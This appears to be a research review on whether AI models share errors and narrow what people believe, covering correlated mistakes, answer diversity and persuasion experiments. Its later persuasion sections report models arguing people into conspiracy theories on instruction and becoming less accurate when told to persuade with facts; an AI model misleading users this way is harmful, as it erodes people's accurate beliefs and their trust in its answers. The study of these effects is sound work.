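The correlation between two sources' errors, *r*, measures how far they go wrong together. At 0, one source's error is no guide to the other's, and at 1 the errors rise and fall in step. Suppose we average the estimates of *N* equally accurate sources, and the errors of every pair correlate at *r*. The average then has (1 + (N − 1)r)/N times the variance of a single source, where variance measures how widely errors scatter. With *n* independent sources, it would have 1/n times that variance. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sources that would do the same job:

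n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Three models whose errors correlate at 0.77 therefore count as about 1.2 sources. A thousand sources count as about 5 if *r* is 0.2, and as about 1.3 if *r* is 0.77. Adding more sources barely helps, because *n* can never exceed 1/*r*.

Human forecasters' errors are also correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites earlier research that estimated the correlation at 0.1 to 0.3, so even a huge crowd may provide only as much information as three to ten independent people. If everyone in the crowd adopted the answers of a few models that make similar errors, the crowd might provide little more information than one person.

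The formula covers only the scatter. If every source overestimates every risk by ten percentage points, averaging leaves that error untouched, whatever *r* is.

### Wrong answers in common

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they pick the same wrong option more often than chance would predict. They used exam questions from two public leaderboards, one from the model-sharing site Hugging Face (349 models, 12,032 questions) and the other Stanford's HELM (71 models, 14,042 questions). On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, pairs of models agreed on an average of 42 per cent of the questions both got wrong, compared with 13 per cent if they had picked wrong options at random. On HELM, where questions have four options, the average was 60 per cent, compared with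 33 per cent at random.

Pairs of models from the same company agreed more. But more accurate models also had more of their errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This makes two leading chatbots less useful for checking each other. The models mostly date from 2023 and 2024, and the best known are GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the Llama 3 family.

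Some of these shared errors have innocent explanations. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong options are nearly right, and good models may be drawn to those. The answer key may also contain mistakes, so that when strong models agree on the right answer, researchers count it as a shared error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions flawed questions as one possible reason why GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence on a small set of difficult science questions.

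Shared errors also distort the scores that developers use. Marking answers by hand is slow, so developers often have one model judge another. Kim and colleagues simulated this by treating a strong model's answers as the answer key. When a weaker model made the same mistake as the judge, the mistake counted as correct and inflated its score. A model more accurate than the judge lost marks wherever it was right and the judge was wrong. The inflation was often worst for models from the judge's own company. A developer relying on such scores could end up preferring models that reproduce the judge's mistakes.

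### Forecasts that miss in the same direction

Events settle forecasting questions, so experts don't need to write the answers. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. All the questions had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, which counted as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

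The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, with pairs ranging from 0.74 to 0.82. By the formula, the three models count as about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro gives 1.3, which is the upper limit for any number of models at that correlation. All three also overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points. Some models' training data may have included the outcomes, so Spiro repeated the analysis without the 154 questions that all three had answered correctly and with extreme confidence, and the correlation was 0.78.

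However, 0.77 probably overstates how much the models' judgement has in common. Two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would miss by 0.5 in the same direction each time, so their errors would correlate perfectly even if neither knew anything about the events. Part of the 0.77 likewise comes from events that hardly anyone could have foreseen. The human range of 0.1 to 0.3 comes from a study published before Metaculus existed, so the human and model figures aren't directly comparable. A fairer test would compare the models with individual Metaculus forecasters on the same questions.

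Spiro then looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. For 179 questions that were open when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Spiro compared the Metaculus community's last forecast before November 2022 with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The community had moved slightly towards the models' forecasts (a correlation of 0.20), but it had also moved towards the truth. After Spiro adjusted for the movement towards the truth, the remaining shift was about 2 per cent of the distance to the models' forecasts, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

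This is weak evidence that people resist the models' errors. The study had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small, and Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled. Their community forecast was far more accurate than any of the three models. An even bigger problem is that the second reading came two months after ChatGPT's release, but the models Spiro used came out in 2024 or later, so no forecaster could have consulted them. Persuasion experiments, which show people a model's answer and record whether they change their minds, are a much more direct test.

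Spiro's last analysis compared human and model errors by subject. For questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release, the community and the models overestimated in much the same subjects, with a correlation of 0.87 across five. Both were about 25 points too high on technology questions. For questions that resolved after the release, the correlation was −0.28. Five subjects are too few to establish much, and a test showed that chance could easily have produced the change.

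Spiro concludes that the models learned people's biases from their training text. This is plausible, but some of the resemblance could arise here too because people and models were judged against the same outcomes. If few of the predicted technologies arrived on time, then every person or model that gave them decent odds made estimates that were too high. If Spiro is right, the main danger is that models will confirm mistakes people already make, so consulting a model will be a poor way to discover them.

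### How much agreement is too much?

Any claim that models agree "too much" needs a baseline, an estimate of how often they would agree if they were independent. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the choice of baseline can determine whether they appear to. Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, which this argument challenges.

Two unrelated models can often be wrong on the same questions because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each get 70 per cent of the questions right. If every question were equally hard and the models' errors were independent, both would be wrong on 9 per cent of them (0.3 × 0.3). But if each model gets 95 per cent right on an easy half and 45 per cent right on a hard half, both will be wrong on about 15 per cent of the questions, even if their errors are independent within each half. A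 researcher who ignored difficulty would attribute the extra 6 points to monoculture.

Jo and colleagues therefore reanalysed the two leaderboards with a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so a wrong option that most models choose counts as difficult. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

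Jo and colleagues also found that the result depends on which models are compared. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, the correlations looked like noise because the method treated questions that all the models got wrong as hard questions. When they added other companies' models, which got some of those questions right, the correlation between OpenAI's models appeared. Monoculture is therefore hardest to detect when all the models being compared share the same errors. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

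They reach no conclusion about monoculture on HELM. They conclude that some exists on Hugging Face, because the models there clustered by who had built them and what they were built from, not by skill in particular subjects.

The right baseline depends on the question being asked. A study of whether AI adds new correlation should adjust for question difficulty, since people also fail on hard questions. But a user who consults a second chatbot gets no warning of an error if both give the same wrong answer, whatever the cause. A wrong answer that nearly every model chooses may also be a common misconception, which is what the critics worry about. A baseline that attributes such errors to difficulty leaves them out of the measured correlation, even though users still receive the wrong answers.

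Multiple-choice tests can also mislead because models may prefer particular answer letters. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the answer options for 24 models and found that this preference was the largest pattern in their errors, apart from overall skill. The pattern depended mostly on one very small model, so letter preference is unlikely to explain Kim's results, but it is still a reason to seek evidence from other kinds of task.

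### Do newer models still err alike?

They do, according to several studies from 2026. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses to a prompt was better and compared their verdicts with trusted labels. The leading models included GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, and the researchers also tested three Gemini models and five small open-weight models, which anyone can download. The results for 400 pairs of responses were:

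| Judges | Number | Mean error correlation | Effective number | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| The same three and three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| All eleven | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Leading models from different companies shared about as many errors with each other as the Gemini models did, so mixing providers did little to reduce the overlap. Adding the small models doubled the effective number of independent judges. But the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok was the most accurate, even though it was the least independent. Adding different models to a panel therefore helps only if they are accurate enough.

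Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for difficulty, and the correlation among the leading models hardly changed. This only partly addresses the baseline problem, because they measured difficulty by the small models' results. The small models' errors were almost uncorrelated with the leading models' errors (0.07), so they are a poor guide to what is hard for the leading models.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used a different baseline. They gave 38 models, including GPT-5.6, ten sets of test questions, one of which targets popular misconceptions. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how likely models were to choose each wrong answer. The pair's agreement still exceeded the baseline by about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Part of that excess may still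 be due to differences in question difficulty, which the adjustment doesn't fully account for. Pairs whose writing shared the fewest patterns had about half as much excess agreement as pairs whose writing shared the most.

Results from forecasting are similar. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, compared the forecasts themselves, which avoids the problem of shared outcomes. On 113 Metaculus questions, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities, while Grok 4 differed more. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but removing it worsened the best combination of forecasts the most. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro made almost no difference, because each could replace the other.

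In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on questions from a prediction market, where people bet on events. Douven trained a simple formula to combine the models' forecasts. It tended to give more weight to models whose errors were unusual, while a model's accuracy made little difference. The human traders were still far more accurate. Even compared with market prices from when each model's training data ended, the models' penalty score for inaccurate forecasts was about twice the traders'.

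The critics' claim that AI models make similar mistakes holds up reasonably well, at least for the leading models. How strongly their errors correlate depends on the task and the baseline, but a second leading chatbot is clearly much less useful than a second independent opinion. Grok 4's results suggest that this isn't inevitable, and developers could perhaps train models to make different mistakes.

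### When everyone uses the same ranking

Shared errors can do harm even when each decision looks like an improvement. The best-known argument for this is Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), which models two firms hiring from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. If both use the algorithm, they may hire weaker people overall than if each had made its own ranking. This is because the firm that chooses second relies on a ranking with the same errors as the first firm's, when a fresh assessment might have identified someone the algorithm undervalued. Earlier warnings about monoculture concerned sudden shocks that hit every user at once, but this loss occurs without one.

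The argument carries over to ideas. A hypothesis that one reader dismisses may appeal to another, unless both are relying on the same assessment.

Kim and colleagues ran a similar test with real CVs and 20 language models. If 20 firms each used a different model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter, about 20 per cent of applicants would get no interviews, compared with 0.3 per cent if the rankings were random and independent. Some of that 20 per cent may have been unsuitable. In a simulated job market, firms made the worst hires when they all used one model and the best when they used the latest models from several companies, even though those models shared more errors than a random selection of models did. Accuracy mattered more than variety there, as it did with Hossain's judges.

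Later theoretical work suggests the danger is smaller, at least in hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that letting firms choose whether to adopt a common system can do society only modest harm. A common system that combines many assessments can even do better than separate ones, because every decision draws on all the information. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market and finds no grave risk. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that results improve greatly if firms anticipate that their rivals will pursue the same top-ranked candidates.

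These replies are less reassuring about contested questions. A firm profits from finding a good candidate whom its rivals have missed, but someone who asks a chatbot about a medical treatment gains nothing from holding an unusual view. Combining assessments also helps only if they contain separate information, and models that make the same mistakes provide little of that.

### The experts wrote the answer key

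Experts, or people relying on them, wrote the answers to most of these tests. When the experts are wrong, a model scores higher by repeating their error than by answering correctly. On an exam from 1975, for example, a model would have gained marks for blaming ulcers on acid and stress. Leaderboards based on these tests therefore can't detect the errors that models share with experts, which are the ones the critics fear most.

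Models might agree with each other even more when experts are wrong than they do when they make mistakes on exams, since they were all trained on the same textbooks and their developers may all steer them towards the same authorities. Or the better models might detect that the evidence is weak. Error rates on exam questions don't show which is more likely. Forecasting questions are a closer comparison because nobody knows the answers in advance, but predicting whether a politician will run for the Senate is very different from judging whether a treatment works.

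Medical reversals would make a better test. Before trial results are published, researchers could ask many models whether the widely used treatments being tested work, then check whether the models had all endorsed the ones that failed. Using old trials would be quicker, but the models may already have read the results. Douven found that the large commercial models' lead over small ones fell from 36 to 9 per cent on questions that resolved after every model's training data ended.

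## Do AI answers show people a narrower range of claims?

A wrong consensus does less damage if people also hear about the alternative. If a chatbot had existed in 1985 and blamed stomach ulcers on acid, but added that two Australians suspected a bacterium, a curious doctor could have followed that up. So it matters how many different claims people see when they ask AI systems about a topic, even if the systems all give the same main answer.

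### Counting claims

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured the epistemic diversity of AI answers, meaning the range of distinct claims about the world in a set of answers. They worry that if people get most of their information through AI systems with a narrow range, the knowledge people can easily find will shrink over time. They call this knowledge collapse.

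The researchers chose 155 topics, some general, such as democracy and nuclear weapons, and the rest about people and events in 12 countries. On each topic, they gave 27 models the same 200 requests, using templates written by people, such as "write me an essay about [topic]". The models came from OpenAI and from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The researchers then processed the 1.7 million responses in three steps.

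1. A language model split each response into single claims, about 70 million in all.
2. A second model compared the claims and put two of them in the same group only if each followed from the other.
3. The researchers worked out each group's share of the claims, *pᵢ*, and combined the shares into one score:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Ecologists use this formula to measure how varied the species in a habitat are. Suppose we collect ten claims about the Berlin Wall from each of two systems. Seven of the first system's claims are that the wall fell in 1989, and the other three are that it went up in 1961, that it divided the city, and that guards shot people who tried to cross. The second system makes the same four claims, the first two three times each and the last two twice each. The first system scores 2.6 and the second 3.9. The score is the number of equally common claims that would give the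 same variety, so a system that makes four distinct claims scores 4 only if it makes them all equally often.

A larger sample also turns up more rare claims, so Wright and colleagues trimmed the samples until each captured about the same share of the claims its system would produce if they kept asking. For comparison, they put up to 40 of Google's top results for each topic through the same steps. These results were often too varied for the sample to reach that share, so the search score is a minimum.

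Every model scored below the search results. Search averaged 3,110, and the best model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621, making it about 16 per cent less diverse. (The University of Copenhagen's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), mistakenly describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7 per cent less varied than Google, but that figure is how much more diverse search was than GPT-5.) Most models scored much lower. A typical model working from memory scored about 940, and retrieval added roughly 660.

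But diversity rose from one generation to the next in every model family except Qwen, with the largest increases in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. This is evidence against the idea that models inevitably get narrower as companies refine them. The study didn't include Claude or Gemini, and its newest model was GPT-5, released in August 2025, so we don't know how general the trend was or whether it has continued.

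Larger models produced less diverse claims than smaller ones. Compared with medium-sized models, small models scored about 220 higher for diversity and large models about 190 lower. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more of their training text and so repeat the same stock claims.

 

Small models also make more factual mistakes, and the score counts every distinct claim, whether or not it is true. Some of their extra variety may therefore be worthless, though search results contain many errors too.

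The comparison with search also describes a population rather than individual users. It compares 200 requests to a model with 40 web pages, and hardly anyone reads 40 pages about a topic. Someone who opens only the first result might see fewer claims than someone who reads one chatbot answer. Searchers also tend to click on the same few results, so the variety they see is probably lower than 3,110. Still, the population is the right level for the critics' argument, because only a few people need to find a neglected idea and develop it.

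AI answers leave out some kinds of claims more than others. For eight countries, Wright and colleagues compared the models' claims with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English version significantly more for five of the countries, and the local version significantly more for none. All the requests were in English, which may partly explain this, but the result suggests that English-speaking users mostly receive the consensus written in English.

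### Similar answers and different ideas

Earlier research was less encouraging. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 responses to each from every model. They used software to score how similar the responses were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

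However, any two answers to the same request will be somewhat alike, and Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that between 20 and 32 per cent of response pairs that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some uniformity remains after this correction. Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the original study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. About 80 per cent of responses compared time to a river, but the rest contained dozens of other images, and time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

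A worse flaw of similarity scores is that they can miss dissent. Wright and colleagues point out that "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and its negation have a similarity of 0.94, so a model that contradicted the consensus half the time could look almost perfectly uniform. When they applied the measure to the responses in their own study, most of the improvement over time disappeared. Counting claims is therefore the better guide to contested questions, and high similarity scores are only weak evidence that models leave out rival views.

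There are good reasons to expect some narrowing. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) review research on style, perspective and reasoning. They argue that pretraining pulls models towards common text and that training on human preferences reduces variety further. Models can adopt other perspectives when a user asks, but they often reproduce only a group's average view.

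### What a model can produce and what it offers

A model may be able to produce alternative answers that never appear in ordinary use. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) distinguish the valid answers people get by asking in the ordinary way (accessible diversity) from those researchers can extract by persistent questioning (latent diversity). They measured latent diversity by repeatedly asking for a new answer and ruling out all the previous ones. Their notion of epistemic diversity is broader than Wright's because it includes explanations and methods of reasoning as well as claims.

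Researchers tested ten models on two kinds of task. The first was to write about a well-known member of a profession, such as a physicist. In ten attempts, models gave only 1.9 to 4 different valid names on average. Even 100 attempts at the physicist request covered only about 6 per cent of the people on Wikipedia's list, and Einstein appeared most often. The second was to prove a mathematical statement, such as that there are infinitely many primes. Mathematicians have published at least 200 proofs of this, but in ten attempts the models gave only Euclid's.

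Persistent questioning recovered far more diversity. In the most extreme case, accessible diversity was a hundredth of latent diversity. Ordinary follow-up requests for alternatives worked about as well as ruling out earlier answers. Asking for ten names at once helped somewhat less, and making the models' word choices more random barely helped. Under persistent questioning, though, some models began to invent people or name people from the wrong profession, and 71 per cent of the names from Qwen 2.5 were invalid.

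Some of this narrowness is harmless. Einstein is a reasonable answer to a request for a famous physicist, and Euclid's proof is short and easy to follow. Kirsten and colleagues agree that a standard answer is often best, and neither task involved a scientific dispute. But if models treat minority positions as they treat lesser-known physicists, they will give a decent account of what a theory's critics think when asked, but won't mention the critics to users who don't know they exist. Mill described a similar pattern, in which heresies survived in small circles without reaching general debate.

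### Favouring what is already in place

Models may also favour existing arrangements. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović tested this in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, published in *Environmental Research Communications*. According to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), chatbots supported going ahead with a plan 70 per cent of the time if it was already in place, but 34 per cent if it was new.

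ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a test using 24 policy dilemmas on animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. In one, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, losing 1 per cent of their emissions savings. The chatbot advised against introducing the pause, but when the pause was already policy and the staffer asked about repealing it, the chatbot advised keeping it. The researchers ran each dilemma with losses from 1 to 100 per cent, once with a new plan and once with an existing one at each level, which made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots. They report that the odds of a recommendation to go ahead were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. That doesn't mean the recommendation was 7.5 times as likely, since 70 per cent is only about double 34 per cent.

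Advice on recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of the effect, and the researchers call their result on electric cars tentative. But in the policy dilemmas, only 6.2 per cent of the variation depended on which chatbot answered, so a second chatbot would probably have leaned the same way.

A preference for existing policy can be reasonable, because repealing a policy is disruptive and somebody presumably examined it before adopting it. Wynes suggests that favouring the status quo might be very good for proven medical advice. People have this preference too. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), participants rated a town layout lower when they believed it was planned than when they believed it already existed.

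There is also a rival explanation for the gap. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that models prefer inaction more than people do, and tend to answer "no" even when a logically equivalent question calls for "yes". In the wind turbine example, the chatbot in effect answered "no" both to introducing the pause and to repealing it. How much of the overall gap these tendencies could explain depends on how the other prompts were worded.

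Either way, the study is only indirect evidence that models repeat expert consensus, because most experts may oppose an existing policy. It bears more on whether models repeat institutional positions. In 2008, British health officials still advised many parents to keep peanuts away from their infants. A chatbot that favoured this advice merely because it was in force would have made the advice a little harder to change.

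### Variety is a poor measure of dissent

None of these measures shows whether people hear about the minority positions that matter. Answers about ulcers in 1980 could have scored well by including hundreds of distinct claims about acid, stress, diet and surgery without mentioning bacteria. But if every answer about the cause of AIDS names HIV, the lack of variety is a good sign. Adding Duesberg's theory that HIV doesn't cause AIDS would raise a diversity score as much as adding Marshall's theory that bacteria cause ulcers would have.

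The score can even fall when a model mentions dissent more reliably. If a model scored 2,621 on a topic and its developer then raised the leading objection to the consensus to one in every hundred claims, keeping the other claims in proportion, the score would drop to about 2,560 by Wright's formula, because the objection would be far more common than a typical claim. The formula gives higher scores when answers differ from one another. If every user received the same fair account of a dispute, the answers would look uniform, even though each user would know more about the dissent than before.

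Uniform answers might also make it easier to combine ideas from different fields. Ghafouri (2025) argues in *The Variance Paradox* that standard explanations give people in those fields a common vocabulary. Ghafouri expects this benefit only if people treat the answers as raw material instead of simply accepting them. The paper is theoretical and presents no new data to test the argument.

A more direct test would adapt Kirsten's method. For each contested question, specialists from rival camps would list the positions that qualified people hold and the main evidence for each. Researchers could then ask chatbots the question in ordinary words and record how often the answers mention each position, and whether its supporters would accept the description. Running the same check on the first few search results would show whether people who switch from search to chatbots hear more or less about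 dissent.

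## Do people come to believe what AI systems tell them?

A chatbot that leaves out the dissenting view does little harm to people who ignore the answer or forget it within a week. Several large experiments have measured whether people change their minds after talking to an AI system, and in some, researchers checked weeks later whether the change had lasted. Most of these experiments concern conspiracy theories or politics, so they are only indirect evidence about expert errors.

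### How many people ask

ChatGPT has an estimated 900 million weekly users, according to *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). Far fewer people regularly ask chatbots about health or news. KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, found that 29 per cent of US adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17 per cent two years earlier. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, weekly use of chatbots for news had risen from 7 to 10 per cent, according to the University of Oxford. Only 1 per cent called chatbots their main source of news, but 17 per cent of people aged 18 to 24 used them for news, according to The Decoder. It is less clear how many people ask chatbots scientific questions.

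Frequent use doesn't always go with belief in official views. KFF also found that people who turn to social media or chatbots for health information at least weekly are more likely than others to endorse false claims about vaccines. This is a correlation, and people who already distrust official advice may be more likely to look elsewhere.

### Conversations about conspiracy theories

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a conversation with GPT-4 made people less confident in conspiracy theories they believed, and that the effect was much the same two months later. To find out why the conversations worked, they ran two more experiments with 2,193 Americans, reported in *Just the Facts* (2026). Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing, gave their reasons, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. An AI model then argued against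 the theory, and the participant rated their confidence again.

With GPT-5.2, average confidence in the theory fell from 80.5 to 65.9. It fell by only 1.4 points among people who talked to the AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Most of those who had leaned towards the theory still believed it afterwards, but 23 per cent leaned against it.

In the other experiment, which used GPT-4, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time:

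| Version of the conversation | Average fall in confidence (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI tries to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts or reasoning was clearly less effective than the standard one, though the groups were too small to show differences of less than about half the effect. The result for informing matters most here, because people who ask a chatbot an ordinary question usually get information, not a deliberate attempt to persuade them.

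The AI changed these participants' minds only when it gave evidence, so they were not simply deferring to it. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but even those with low trust moved by about 11 points. However, hardly anyone can check a dozen factual claims during a conversation, so while the participants may have judged the argument for themselves, they mostly had to take the AI's word for the facts.

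### Political opinions and accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. They instructed 19 models to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. After a conversation that typically lasted nine minutes, people agreed with that position more than people who had no such conversation, by an average of about 9 points on a 100-point scale. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's initial effect remained. Perhaps changes in political opinions fade more than changes in beliefs about conspiracies because people keep hearing the other side.

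The models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive, but it also made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, fact-checking rated 62 per cent of claims as accurate with this instruction and 78 per cent with other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model and instructions would move opinions by about 16 points, and that 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

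People were persuaded by the amount of apparent evidence they saw. The false claims don't seem to have helped, since a model that the researchers told to make up information became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. The effect of amount gives an established view an advantage over a new one, whichever is right, because an AI system can find far more to say for a theory with thousands of papers behind it than for one with three.

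A dissenter would also struggle to argue more persuasively than an AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than elite debaters, four of them world champions.

But people rarely use chatbots for this kind of debate. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analysed real conversations and found that 89.5 per cent of users' political messages were for seeking information, writing or processing documents. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political discussions with a chatbot outside a survey.

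### Belief or compliance?

Someone who agrees with an AI system may just be going along with it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) distinguished this from independent agreement by recording what people thought before they saw the AI's answer.

In one of their experiments, participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. The right answer was "sad" exactly half the time, but an AI system trained on slightly skewed human judgements labelled the faces "sad" 65 per cent of the time. Each participant gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and could then switch. Participants switched about a third of the time when the AI's answer differed from theirs, but only 11 per cent of the time when another person's did.

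Participants' first answers shifted too. Unlike the switching, this is hard to explain as mere compliance, because participants gave their first answers before they saw what the AI said about that set of faces. The share of "sad" answers rose from 51 per cent in the first round with the AI to 61 per cent in the last. Participants who saw other people's answers, which were less skewed, showed no such change. So people had learned the AI's bias and were applying it on their own.

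In another task, participants estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. An accurate algorithm improved their own estimates, and a biased one skewed them by about as much. Yet participants thought the biased algorithm had influenced them less than the accurate one had. People can therefore pick up an AI system's errors without noticing, but an accurate system can also improve their judgment.

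Judging faces in half a second is very different from having a view on vaccines, because people have no prior opinion about a set of faces and no reasons to rely on.

Teng and colleagues tested moral judgements, which people usually hold more firmly. They had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were, then discuss some of them with a chatbot that was secretly instructed to change their ratings. The ratings moved in the intended direction, and among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, they had not moved back. But the chatbot nearly always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people rate the same thing again. The researchers report that they ruled this out, but the study was small, so the result needs repeating.

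None of this shows what months of ordinary use do to people's beliefs, and two longer studies measured other things. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a month-long experiment with OpenAI on whether people come to prefer AI to humans for emotional support. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants rated a chatbot as more competent and useful with each session, so perhaps people trust these systems more as they use them. Yet in some of the conspiracy experiments, frequent AI users were harder to persuade, and Spiro found no clear sign that Metaculus forecasters had moved towards the models' errors.

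### Users who look for agreement

In the persuasion experiments, the AI was instructed to argue for a position, but in everyday use people choose the questions and may ask ones that favour what they already think. For *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) asked 115 Americans to research a controversial topic, such as universal health care, using either a conventional search engine or a GPT-4 chatbot. Both drew on the same balanced set of articles.

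People using the search engine looked about equally often for material on each side. Among chatbot users, the share of queries favouring their own view was about 15 percentage points higher than the share opposing it. When both groups then read two new articles, chatbot users also showed a stronger preference than search users for the one they agreed with. But opinions on the topic hardly changed in either group.

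In a second experiment, with 223 people, a chatbot slanted against users' views hardly changed their opinions, although their essays seemed to include more of the opposing arguments. A chatbot slanted towards users' views made their opinions slightly more extreme. The sessions were short and used an older model, but the results suggest that an AI system doesn't change people's minds just by presenting the other side. Someone with a minority view may even become more convinced of it, especially if the model defers to its users.

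### The same power works on true beliefs

If AI can talk people out of false beliefs, it could help counter misinformation, but it could also talk them out of true beliefs that most experts reject. Users often can't tell which is happening. In an earlier poll by KFF, 56 per cent of US adults were not confident that they could tell whether what a chatbot told them was true.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether AI could weaken or strengthen belief in conspiracy theories among 3,996 Americans. Participants chose theories they were unsure about. When a version of GPT-4o without safeguards argued against the theory, belief fell by 12.1 points. When it argued for the theory, belief rose by 13.6 points, and participants rated its arguments as stronger. The standard version of GPT-4o had similar effects.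 Arguing for the truth gave the AI little advantage on average, although very large changes of mind were more common when it argued against the theory.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theories. It still reduced belief in them by 11 points, but raised it by only 4.6. Among newer models, GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote the theories and argued against them instead, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied.

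A rule about accuracy helps when the accepted account is right, as it is for most conspiracy theories, but it would help much less when experts are wrong. In 1985 an AI system could have said that acid-lowering drugs heal ulcers and that most specialists blamed acid. Both claims would have passed a fact-check, but the conclusion that acid was to blame would still have been wrong. The experiments offer some support for this worry, because even the conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 5 to 12 points.

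People can change their minds back. When the AI promoted a theory and a second conversation then corrected its false claims, people's belief in the theory fell below where it had started. But that correction came within minutes and from the same kind of source. The correction of an expert error may come years later from a dissenter, while AI systems are still giving the old answer.

None of these experiments tested persuasion towards a consensus that later proved wrong. Researchers could test this with medical reversals. For example, they could recruit nursing students who don't know the result of the large trial of thigh-length compression stockings after a stroke. A model could make the case for the stockings to some of the students, using only evidence available before the trial, while the others read the old guideline. The researchers could then show all the students the trial and see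 how many in each group changed their minds. If fewer did so in the group that had talked to the AI, that would be direct evidence for the critics.

### Believing and speaking

People can also keep a belief but stop talking about it. In the 1970s the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described this as a spiral of silence, in which people who think they are in the minority keep quiet because they fear isolation. Their silence makes the minority look smaller than it is, so more of its members stop speaking. Surveys have generally found only a weak link between feeling outnumbered and keeping quiet.

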